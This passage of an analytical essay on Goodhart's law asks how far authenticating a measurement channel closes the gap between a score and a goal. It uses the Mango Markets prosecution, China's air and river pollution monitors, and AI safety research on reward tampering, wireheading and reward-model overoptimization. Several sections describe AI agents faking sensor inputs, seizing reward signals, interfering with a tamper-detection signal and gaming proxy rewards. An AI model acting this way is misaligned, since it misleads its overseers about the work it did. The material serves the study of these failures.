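A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud and vacated the other two convictions, leaving the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute him again on those charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. On the wire fraud charge, the judge wrote that Eisenberg had not represented anything untrue, because the platform had automatically measured the actual value of the collateral. He also found no evidence that pressing "borrow" on Mango obliged a user to repay.

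Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. In a filing on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" itself conveys an intent to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health, DL News reports. Their argument is about what Eisenberg promised and does not depend on the price having been false.

Market manipulation is a different charge because it concerns the trades themselves. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the broader market, not by Mango's rules. A law against manipulation can therefore apply to trades that move a price before it is measured, even when every report of that price is accurate.

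### Definitions that reach past the sensor

AI researchers have run into the same boundary and mostly placed it further out than the sensor. For Everitt and colleagues, the observation O that reaches the program computing the reward depends on two things:

O = O(S; Θ)

S describes the state of the world, including the features that matter for the task, and Θ describes how those features show up in the observation. Some changes in Θ are harmless, as when a robot turns its head and its camera sees a different part of the room. An agent tampers with its input if it pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended.

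Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing a diamond, a rock and a goal area. The agent is supposed to push the diamond into the goal area. Its camera covers only four squares, up and to the right of where it stands, and the reward program counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one particular square adds a fake diamond to a square of the agent's view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the lens, which go wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by stepping on the diamond square until fakes fill its view, and then going to the goal area. The program then counts four diamonds, though the real one hasn't moved and the count could never exceed one without the fakes. Signing every frame as it leaves the camera would make no difference, because the fakes are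 in the view before the camera records it.

The same definition covers a picture held in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the observation's relation to the full state of the world is unchanged, but its relation to the feature that mattered is lost. Everitt and colleagues loosely suggest defining this relation by how the observation would change if someone intervened on the feature. If someone removed the real diamond from the grid, the agent with the taped lens would still see four.

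This definition and the one used for the city (changing R without changing M) lead to different answers in the earlier cases whenever the action takes place outside the instrument.

| Case | Does R change while M stays the same? | Does the relation between observation and task leave its intended range? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged data | Yes | Yes |
| Gauze in the inlet | Yes, if M is the air outside it | Yes |
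| Hairdryer beside a thermometer | No | Yes |
| Signed photograph of a screen | No | Yes |
| Inflated token price | No | Yes, if the lenders assumed independent buyers |
| Streets closed around the monitor | No | Debatable |

Closing the streets is a debatable case because it also changes what a reading means. A score of 70 indicated a city at about 70 when traffic was running, but now it indicates a city at 50. Still, engineers who put a monitor beside a road must have expected some quiet Sundays, so an empty street is arguably within the intended range, while a hose blowing filtered air at the inlet is not. On that view, the traffic ban is gaming. Everitt and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this distinction, saying at one point that reward tampering excludes gaming and at another that input tampering is a type of gaming.

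Stuart Armstrong approaches the question through wireheading, a term that recalls experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), he imagines an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. If it builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air, he counts that as wireheading, although the barometers are accurate. He is much less sure about an AI that fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because that outcome, though terrible, would raise the pressure the barometers were there to measure. So the test is roughly whether the AI has taken over the measuring arrangement or changed the property being measured. Closing two streets is rather like building a large, leaky dome, so this test may class the traffic ban as wireheading rather than gaming.

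Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an encyclopedia entry that includes remarks by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats tampering with a measuring channel as the same problem as feeding it misleading input. In its example, a person wants an AI to put an apricot on a plate. The AI sees the plate through a camera, and the person presses a reward button whenever she sees an apricot there. The AI could make fake apricots that fool her, seize the button, change how a press of the button registers, or take control of the reward signal directly. Most people would call only the last three tampering. In Arbital's account, all four arise because the person wants an apricot in the environment, while training has taught the AI to seek a particular input. These goals are different even if the apricot and the input have always occurred together.

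Arbital describes a proposed, untested toy experiment in which the reward could stop matching the goal. The environment has a list of hidden variables, and the first, E₁, stands for the apricot. During early training, the designers restrict the agent's actions, say to numbers between 0 and 0.5, so that it can affect only some of the variables. While the others stay at zero, the reward equals E₁. Then the designers lift the restriction. Some of the newly available variables also produce reward, more easily than E₁ does and without any apricot. With ordinary training methods, Arbital expects the agent to learn to make apricots at first and to switch to the easier routes later. The switch requires no tampering, only a wider range of actions, and whether the new variables belong to the "channel" or to the "world" makes no difference to what the agent learns.

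### Extending the channel to the goal

The wider definitions lead to an objection to the whole argument. If heating the air beside a thermometer is tampering, then a tamper-proof channel would prevent it, and the sealed city monitor never had such a channel. The channel should include the streets around the monitor, then the next streets, and so on outwards until it reaches the goal. R then depends only on G and noise, and the gap is gone. On this view, the claim that a tamper-proof channel leaves a gap is true only because its defenders define the channel too narrowly.

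This is correct as a point about words. In the city's graph, we can put M inside the channel and call G the measured state. The arrow from the nearby traffic to M then leads into the channel, so securing the channel means cutting that arrow.

But securing the wide channel takes different work. For the narrow channel, the government needs a sealed casing, a secret key and regular inspections, and engineers can list the parts they have to protect. For the wide one, it has to find everything within the city's reach that affects the air at the inlet, apart from the city's general air quality. This includes traffic, water cannon, street washing and even a bakery two doors upwind. To block or correct for each of these, the government has to know when a change at the inlet reflects a change across the city, and if it could tell that in general, it would hardly need the monitor.

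If the principal defines the channel narrowly, engineers can try to secure it, but the gap between M and G stays open. Premise 2 can hold, and the gap arises because the city can reach other causes of M (premise 3). Securing a widely defined channel would close the gap, because premise 3 is false whenever premise 2 holds under that definition. But securing it means solving the original problem, which makes premise 2 extremely hard to satisfy, so the objection only moves the difficulty from premise 3 to premise 2.

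Arbital gives a reason to think that a very capable optimizer would make extending the channel even harder. Suppose the designers add a second signal, Q, that reports whether anyone has interfered with the reward signal. As the agent's range of action widens, it must eventually become able to interfere with Q too. And if an experimenter builds a simulation in which some sense signal always matches the apricot perfectly, an agent that succeeds there may only have learned to pursue the signal. A real AI could produce that signal by putting a television screen in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues doubt that even the narrow channel would stay secure, since they do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep up with agent capabilities indefinitely. They prefer agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

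The dilemma is less severe against optimizers of ordinary ability, though, because a principal can stop partway. In the sealed city, the government could get at most 29% of the ideal surplus. Suppose it now forbids any special measures within 200 metres of the monitor, and a unit of effort on the streets beyond that adds only 0.5 to the score instead of 2. With everything else unchanged, the attainable share rises to 87%. The remaining local causes of M are now weak, although the government has neither reached the goal nor come close to listing every cause.

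How far a principal has to extend the channel depends on how far the goal lies from the sensor. Pilots at Charles de Gaulle need the temperature of the air near the runway, so a proper fence, a camera and an automatic comparison with neighbouring stations would close most of the gap. The actual fixes were smaller. Clubic reports that someone put a little pink padlock on the door of the sensor's shelter. Polymarket switched to the thermometer at Le Bourget airport, which Aakash Gupta, an analyst of prediction markets, dismissed as replacing one exposed data point with another of the same standard. When the goal is clean air across a whole city, no fence can enclose it, and China's reforms of its monitoring stations had to contend with that.

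### Kind or degree

The hard cases suggest that channel tampering and upstream intervention differ in degree. Gauze can sit a centimetre inside the monitor's inlet or a centimetre outside it, a filter can hang in front of the monitor, and a tent can cover the station. Somewhere in this series people stop calling it tampering, but it's hard to name a physical fact that changes at that point. The resources each intervention takes and its effect on the real goal also vary smoothly along the series, and these determine how much effort the optimizer puts into each one.

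The data link and the world outside the sensor still differ in kind in what a checker needs to know. Inside the data link, a later record should equal an earlier one, and anyone can check this without knowing what the number is for. A signature can therefore protect pollution scores, token prices and photographs of cars equally well. Outside the sensor, there is no earlier record to compare with. Whether a quiet street counts as a normal Sunday or as fraud depends on what the principal wanted the monitor to represent, so a checker needs some account of the goal.

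The instrument itself lies between the two. To say that gauze has blocked the inlet, a technician needs the manufacturer's specification, which describes how the monitor should respond to dust but does not mention the city. Everitt and colleagues point to a similar difference in AI systems. A reward function is a program, and its designers can run it on any input they like to see what comes out. The relation between the world and that input is much harder to query, because someone would have to put the world into each state first. (When an AI's task is to write software, the work and the tests may sit on the same computer, and exploits of software tests blur even this difference.)

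For the argument about the city, the channel should therefore end at the outer edge of what the instrument's specification covers. Under this convention, the gauze is channel tampering, and the hairdryer, the photographed screen and the inflated token are upstream interventions. In ordinary speech the hairdryer would also count as tampering, and a court could reasonably agree. But the convention lets an engineer test whether a channel is tamper-proof without first being told what clean air across the city would look like.

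## Which Goodhart failures authentication removes

If the channel ends at the edge of the instrument's specification, the gap between report and goal splits into two parts:

R − G = (R − M) + (M − G)

Part of the gap between proxy and goal arises inside the channel, where a faulty line can garble a number or an official can forge one. The rest arises in the world, before the instrument takes a reading. Authentication reduces only the part that arises in the channel, and it doesn't remove all of that, because a signed reading still contains the sensor's ordinary noise.

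Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart failures into four variants by mechanism (lucky errors, extreme conditions, interventions, opponents). Each mechanism can operate in the measuring channel or in the world, so authentication removes only part of each variant, and the proportion it removes differs greatly between them.

### Regressional: lucky errors

Suppose the central government compares many cities and gives a prize to the one with the highest air-quality score. The winner probably has clean air, but measurement errors probably also raised its score, since it would have lost if they had lowered it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect.

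Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of AI training, prove a formula for how far the goal falls short. Measure everything as a deviation from the average city, and assume normal errors that are independent of the goal and of each other. With their noise term split in two, the formula becomes

E[G | R = r] = r × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(M − G) + Var(R − M))

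Let Var(G) be 1. Ignoring sensor noise, differences between the air at the inlet and the city's air add a variance of 0.5 to the readings, and a bad transmission line adds another 0.5. A reading of 3 then predicts G = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If the monitor signs its readings, the garbled ones fail the check and the monitor sends them again. This reduces the variance of the readings from 2 to 1.5, so a reading of 3 now predicts G = 3 × 1/1.5 = 2. The prediction is still 1 below the reading because of the monitor's location.

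Authentication also helps the government choose a better city. Among 100 such cities, the one with the highest reading has an air quality of 1.77 on average before the government secures the line and 2.05 afterwards. A government that could see G directly would choose a city at about 2.51.

Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest variant to correct, because a principal who knows the variances can apply Bayes' rule. For the bad line, the correction halves every reading. The government is then no longer disappointed, but the same city wins because the order of the readings is unchanged. The correction changes the order only if the monitors differ in quality. For instance, an unsealed reading of 3 predicts 1.5, which is less than the 1.67 predicted by a sealed reading of 2.5.

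*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the four-way scheme, questions whether this variant has much to do with Goodhart's original law. The objection has some merit. As long as the errors are normal and independent, a higher score still means more of the goal on average, so extra optimization pressure at worst wastes effort.

### Extremal: readings nobody had seen before

Demski and Garrabrant compare the step from regressional to extremal failure to the step from interpolation to extrapolation. The relation between M and G may have held perfectly well across all past records and still fail beyond them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The analyst may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line through a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may change regime at some threshold a:

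G = M + x if M ≤ a

G = M + y if M > a

Suppose the monitor measures only dust. Up to a score of 80, dust and other pollutants have always fallen together, so x = 0. Beyond 80, the factories can cut dust further only by switching to a process that emits an invisible toxic gas, so y = −30. A city that scores 79 has air worth 79, but a city that scores 85 has air worth 55, even though its dust reading is authentic and correct.

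Authentication removes readings that no physical state could have produced. Suppose 1,000 cities have the same variances as before, and the line is secure except that ten random cities can forge a reading of 10. If the government rewards the top ten, all ten winners are forgers, and their air quality is average, at 0. If the government stops the forgery and nobody finds another way to game the readings, the top ten will have air quality of about 2.2.

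The ten cheats might instead blow filtered air at their inlets, and suppose this raises M to 3 but no further. About seven honest cities have readings above 3, so only three or so of the cheats win a prize, and the winners' air averages about 1.6. The physical limit has done a good deal of the work that the seal couldn't do. But a better fan that raised M to 5 would put all ten cheats back on top. A seal therefore helps against extreme readings only if the real extremes that a cheat can produce are modest compared with what honest cities achieve. (Simply rejecting impossible readings would also catch the forged 10, without any cryptography, though it would miss a forged 3.)

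### Why the tail of the error matters

The forgers did so much damage because a few very large errors outweighed everything else. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* derives when this happens, assuming the score is the goal plus an independent discrepancy.

Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, and look only at proposals that score above 10. All of them owe their score mainly to a large discrepancy. For a power law, where the chance of an error of size x shrinks like a power of x, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error needed to get there in the first place. If the density falls as x to the power −β, the average score of those above a threshold m, for proposals with goal g, is

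m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

With m = 10 and β = 4, the worthless proposals (g = 0) that pass the threshold have an average score of 15, and the perfect ones (g = 1) average 14.5. Among the top scorers, a higher score therefore indicates a slightly lower expected goal value. As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected proposals rises at first, then falls back to that of a random draw. An exponential discrepancy is the borderline case, because the expected overshoot doesn't depend on g. Past a certain point, a higher score in this case gives no information about the goal, but pursuing it does no harm.

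How selective the principal can safely be depends on the distributions of the errors and the goal. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 and the errors are normal, the correlation among the top scorers stays reasonably strong until the principal selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the errors instead follow a power law and the goal is bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against being more selective than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also follows a power law, the principal can be much more selective before problems appear, and if the goal's tail is thicker than the errors' tail, the score remains an excellent guide.

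The effect of authentication depends on which error has the thicker tail, the channel error R − M or the remaining error M − G, because the thicker-tailed error dominates their sum at the extremes. Errors in an open channel plausibly have very thick tails, since a forger can add a zero to a number as easily as change a digit. If R − M has the thicker tail, sealing the channel changes the kind of failure as well as its size. If M − G has the thicker tail, as with a token price that has no ceiling, sealing makes almost no difference at the highest values.

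El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users drift towards whatever it shows them. The developers choose the algorithm's step size with a test that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, test scores and real satisfaction correlated at 0.8, but the setting with the best test score had a real score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting available. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, but nobody falsified a test score, so signing the scores would not have prevented the failure.

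Most of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. It often won't be, since a city that pays for street-washing out of its boiler budget improves M at the expense of G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the assumption. For a normal goal with variance a, a normal discrepancy with variance b and a covariance of c between them, the expected goal among scores above a high threshold m is about

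m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, this is two thirds of m, which matches the earlier example, where a reading of 3 gave a predicted goal of 2. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance. The goal then keeps rising with the score even as the correlation between them fades, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case. In their formula, a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 give a fraction of −¼, so optimizing the score makes the goal worse even without heavy tails.

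They also show that thicker tails don't always do more harm, because how the discrepancy depends on the goal can matter more than how thick its tail is. In one of their examples, the discrepancy has a power-law tail, and large discrepancies tend to come with small values of the goal. At a threshold of 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 for a tail of shape 3 and about 0.001 for the lighter tail of shape 4.

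### Causal: three kinds of path

The first two variants can occur when a principal only chooses among existing options, but causal failures require someone to act. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. Enough windmills in one area slow the wind there, so the model no longer applies, even though it was right when the regulator used it.

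Let A be an action by the city or the government. It can raise the score along three paths:

A → R (through the channel)

A → L → M → R (through the measured state alone, L being local traffic)

A → G → M → R (through the goal)

In the city with three kinds of effort, forgery used the first path, cleaning beside the monitor used the second, and general cleaning used the third. Sealing the measuring channel blocks only the first path.

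One action can raise the score in several ways. Suppose the city replaces its diesel buses, and the monitor stands beside the bus depot. Cleaner air across the city raises the score by 5 points, and the drop in exhaust at the depot adds 15. A technician also installs an unauthorised software update on the monitor that adds 10. The score rises by 30 and the goal by 5. A secure channel would block the update, so the score would rise by 20, but the government couldn't tell from the readings that only 5 of those points reflect the whole city.

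The buses are what Manheim and Garrabrant call a shared cause, because they affect both the goal and the metric. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Marks rise on two tests, and afterwards the marks on one probably predict the marks on the other less well. They point out that such an intervention can still leave people better off, as the buses do. The harm comes later, if the government keeps trusting the score as much as before.

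### Adversarial: forgery and its alternatives

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures according to whether the regulator created the motive. In the first group, an agent already has its own aims and knows how the regulator selects. The regulator's score is its goal plus an error, and the agent looks for places where the error is large. For example, the government might exempt cities with high scores from factory inspections. The owner of a dirty factory then builds it in a city whose monitor makes the air look cleaner than it is. Monitors that understate pollution are unrelated to dirty factories across all cities, but the two become correlated among the exempt cities because the owner has used the government's selection rule to avoid inspection.

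In the second group, the regulator offers a reward for something and people really deliver it. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Numbered tags and a register could have stopped anyone from handing in the same snake twice, but they would not have caught the breeders, who were handing in real dead cobras.

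Authentication is very effective against forgery and against the replay of old readings, whether the culprit is the city, a rival city or a gambler. Three other strategies survive:

- Camouflage makes a bad state look good to the instrument. A factory can switch to a fuel whose fumes the sensor doesn't detect.
- Selective exposure controls what the instrument encounters. The factory can run at full power only when the wind carries its smoke away from the monitor.
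- A known rule invites exploitation. If the bonus depends on reaching 60, the city can stop cleaning at 60.

Selective exposure is easy to confuse with selective submission, in which the city sends the good records and withholds the bad ones. Authentication can help with selective submission. If the government expects a signed, consecutively numbered record every hour, it can easily see when one is missing. The numbering doesn't reveal selective exposure, because smoke that blows away from the sensor doesn't cause a missing record.

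*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection holds here because the category includes both forgers and cobra breeders, and a signature stops only the forgers.

### Reward models: over-optimization through an intact channel

Researchers have carefully measured what happens in AI training without tampering. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. If developers optimize the language model too hard for the reward model's score, its answers eventually get worse. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022.

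Human judgements on that scale would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people, and its scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its verdicts on pairs of answers and served as proxies. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As a measure of pressure they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The true score followed

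d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants α and β that depended on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and then declines, while the proxy's score goes on rising. Gao and colleagues settled on this curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In this experiment, the proxy's integrity was intact. The optimizer received every score as the proxy produced it, so authentication would not have reduced the gap between the two curves. One can call the proxy an inaccurate instrument or an invalid measure.

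Gao and colleagues related their constants to the four variants. Regressional failure shows up as the difference between the slope of the proxy's score and α. It cannot explain the decline, because under their assumptions the true score would always rise with the proxy's. They attributed the decline, and so β, mostly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. They expected causal failure to look like regressional failure in their data. If informative answers happen to be long, a proxy may reward length, and optimization then produces long answers that are no more informative. They expected no adversarial failure, because they thought the models of the time were too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. Their design excluded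 any mismatch between what people's labels reward and what those people want.

Later research found that this decline is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tried many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the fall by treating every possible policy as a point in a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the optimizer reaches a wall of the solid, it slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. They used this to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall.

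The true reward may not rise even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model for legal reasoning on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Heavy tails also matter when the reward includes a penalty for KL divergence, which developers commonly add to keep the model near its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true quality. Suppose one in every thousand of the model's answers has an error of +1,000, which raises its average reward by 1. The resulting divergence is about p log(p/q), where p is the new frequency of such answers and q the old one. If q was one in a billion, as it might be under a power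 law, the divergence is about 0.014. If the errors are standard normal, q is so small that the divergence is about 500.

Catastrophic Goodhart, in which reward grows without bound while true quality doesn't improve, can't occur if the reward is bounded or light-tailed. Developers therefore have a good reason to secure the grader, since a system that could write its own score could pick any number. But a secured grader may still be unsafe to optimize without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can grow without bound under light tails if the error is also independent of quality, though they think this assumption probably fails in practice. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

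More data makes the proxy better, but slowly. Gao and colleagues had found no neat law for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and report that it fits their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log N)

where K is the KL divergence the developers allow and N the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Once K exceeds log N, more pressure brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. If data is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log N, so developers with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

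Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimization also helps. In the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues, k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the true score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. Retraining does not reduce regressional failure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes diminishing gains from retraining and adds that evaluators with stronger reasoning are not necessarily more robust. Authentication can't substitute for any of these measures, because it adds no information about which answers people prefer.

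### Where the classification changes the verdict

Quiet streets beside the monitor can illustrate three of the four Goodhart variants, depending on why they are quiet. If the government picks the city with the highest score and the streets happen to be quiet, the failure is regressional. If the government diverts traffic to improve its figures, the failure is causal. If the city diverts traffic to earn the bonus, the failure is both adversarial and causal. Authentication prevents none of these failures, because the traffic changes M itself.

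A tamper-proof channel removes errors introduced inside the channel, whichever type of Goodhart failure they are. Such an error is regressional if a faulty line produced it at random, extremal if the number is absurdly high, causal if the government altered its own figures, and adversarial if the city altered them.

Whether authentication removes a whole variant of Goodhart failure depends on which cases the variant includes. The claim that authentication solves most of the adversarial problem is nearly true if traffic bans and cobra breeding count as causal failures, but false if they count as adversarial ones. The answer also depends on what counts as part of the channel, as with the gauze in the inlet. Authentication usually removes errors in the channel and leaves errors in the world, but a wind gauge that reads low in strong winds is an exception, because only calibration removes its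 error.

With the channel ending where the instrument's specification does, the verdicts are as follows.

| Variant | Part that authentication removes | Part that it leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Random corruption in transit | Sensor noise and chance differences between M and G | A reading of 3 predicts G = 2 instead of 1.5, still short of 3 |
| Extremal | Readings that no physical state could produce | Real extremes at which M and G part company, and instruments outside their range | The forged 10 disappears, but a dust score of 85 still goes with air worth 55 |
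| Causal | Paths through the channel | Paths through M alone | Of a 30-point rise, the 10 points from software disappear and the 15 from the bus depot stay |
| Adversarial | Forgery and replay, whoever attempts them | Camouflage, selective exposure and exploitation of a known rule | Nobody can hand in the same cobra twice, but breeding cobras still pays |

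## What happened when China secured its pollution monitors

China's central government secured its air-quality monitors in two stages. Between 2012 and 2014 it had stations across the country send it their readings directly, and in 2016 it transferred operation of the stations from city governments to outside firms. Cities switched at different times and had falsified their data to different degrees, so economists could treat each stage as a natural experiment, a comparison created by a policy change rather than by researchers.

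City leaders' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which had come to include pollution, and their own staff collected the pollution readings (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*).

Much of the Chinese evidence shows only that cities cleaned more around their monitors than elsewhere. A smaller part suggests that cities turned to other methods because forgery had become harder.

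### The overnight jump in reported pollution

Before automation, a city's environmental bureau collected and submitted the readings, and nobody validated them. The bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. Under the new system, each station sent its readings in real time, the government published them every hour, and an alert went off if readings from nearby stations were inconsistent. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same.

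Greenstone and colleagues found the exact switching date for 123 cities with 654 stations. They fitted one trend to the readings before the switch and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the two trends on the day of the switch. Changing the reporting system should not make the air dirtier that day, but reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities. In the terms used for the imaginary city, R moved towards M, which did not change.

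An end to cheating may not explain the whole jump. Half the cities in the first wave switched before their deadline, so officials may have chosen a date when the air was about to improve, which would have hidden some of the earlier under-reporting. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required 20 hours of readings for a valid daily average instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues checked that this change alone would not produce the result. Missing data is a harder problem, because 49 cities had reported no PM10 for more than two months before the switch, which makes a before-and-after comparison in any one of them unreliable.

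In the 74 cities without such gaps, the average jump was 29 micrograms, or 17 when more precise estimates are given more weight. The jump was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air had hidden more pollution. The 35% figure is therefore an average across some cities that had falsified a lot and many that may have falsified little or nothing.

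The cheating was concentrated in PM10 readings, which determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time. There was little to gain from falsifying readings for other pollutants. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

The published version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), describes the 35% increase as both immediate and lasting. The working paper compares cities that automated on 1 January 2013 with cities that had not yet done so, and finds reported PM10 still 24% to 32% higher over the following year. Residents seem to have found the new figures useful. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after automation, though news coverage of pollution was growing at the same time.

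This is the clearest evidence in favour of securing a channel. The central government had been relying on numbers that were badly wrong in many cities, and real-time reporting immediately corrected much of the error. Satellite data show that it did not make the air cleaner that day. Whether it did later depends on what cities did once they could no longer edit the numbers.

### Cleaner air within three kilometres

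*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines where cities put their effort after automation. It uses satellite estimates of PM2.5, the finest particles the monitors measure, for grid cells across the country from 2008 to 2017. Before automation, pollution near the monitors and in unmonitored areas followed similar trends. Afterwards, pollution within 3 km of a monitor was 3.2% lower relative to unmonitored areas.

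*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the estimated reduction in pollution across whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction shrinks steadily with distance from the monitor and approaches zero beyond 120 km. If cities had mainly pushed their smoke out of the monitors' range, pollution should have risen farther out, but the estimates don't show that. Cities seem more likely to have cut pollution a little everywhere and more near the monitors.

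Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents in which 72 cities openly set out special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions, dust suppression and rules on burning coal. After automation, the probability that satellites detected heat from industrial activity within 3 km of a monitor fell by 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas. Relative humidity near the monitors rose, as would be expected if cities were spraying water there.

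Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) reported that during smog in November 2017, the city of Shaoyang in Hunan province sent two trucks to spray water near two of its monitoring stations. The city had bought the trucks to suppress dust at construction sites and elsewhere. In Changde, in the same province, mist cannons ran near a station twice in one day in January 2018. Spraying changes the air before it reaches the monitor, unlike the cotton padding that officials in Xi'an stuffed into their monitors, but the provincial authorities still treated it as a violation. Peng Yingdeng, an environmental engineer, told Caixin that dust made up 10% to 20% of PM2.5 in the southern provinces, so spraying could change a reading noticeably without reducing most of the pollution.

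The 3.2% gap alone shows only that cleanup effort was uneven. China automated its monitors during a national campaign against pollution that set new targets for every province, and these stronger incentives would have encouraged cleaning near monitors even if nobody had ever forged a reading. But Yang and colleagues also found a larger gap in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system. We would expect this if cities switched from forging data to cleaning near monitors, since those cities lost the most when forgery became harder. The evidence is inconclusive because the cities that had falsified most were also poorer and dirtier, and may have had other reasons to concentrate on the areas near monitors.

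Satellite estimates also call for caution because satellites do not measure PM2.5 directly. As *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) points out, researchers estimate it from haze with atmospheric models and often calibrate the results against ground monitors. Estimates calibrated this way are not fully independent of the monitors they are supposed to check.

Still, automation exposed under-reporting equal to about a third of the measured pollution, while the gap that later opened around the monitors was about a thirtieth. The comparison is rough because the pollutants and methods differ, and because a satellite estimate for an entire grid cell can miss a truck's effect on the air beside an inlet. But even if the true local effect were three times as large, the central government would have been much better informed after automation than before.

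### Rivers, and the pollutants that did not count

Chinese officials had faced a similar situation a decade earlier on rivers, where the incentive is easier to see because a water-quality station can detect only what flows down to it. A factory just upstream of the station worsens the reading, while an identical factory just downstream doesn't affect it.

*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares polluting firms immediately upstream and downstream of the monitors between 2000 and 2007. The upstream firms emitted over 57% less, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollutants in the water. Their productivity was also more than 24% lower, because they had spent money on equipment that cleans waste water but doesn't increase output. The downstream firms paid less in emission fees although they emitted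 more.

The government had placed most stations in the 1990s, when readings did not yet affect anyone's career, and had chosen the sites for hydrological reasons such as the river's depth and speed. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003, when the government began to link readings to promotion. There was no gap in industries that don't pollute, and no significant gap where local leaders had no prospect of promotion.

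Nearly all of this is evidence of uneven effort. Once the readings mattered, officials regulated the firms that affected them, and a city would do that whether or not its station was secure. He and colleagues also report that the gap was particularly large at automated stations, where data was harder to falsify, and they infer that officials had been manipulating the readings at manual ones. If so, officials who couldn't change the readings instead put more pressure on the factories that affected them, which is displacement. But the ministry automated stations on large rivers and lakes first, and officials may have been stricter there for other reasons.

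River water at the stations did improve, by an average of more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. National industrial emissions of COD fell over the same years. The policy therefore had a real effect, though the readings probably exaggerate it because they were taken just downstream of the most tightly regulated factories on a river.

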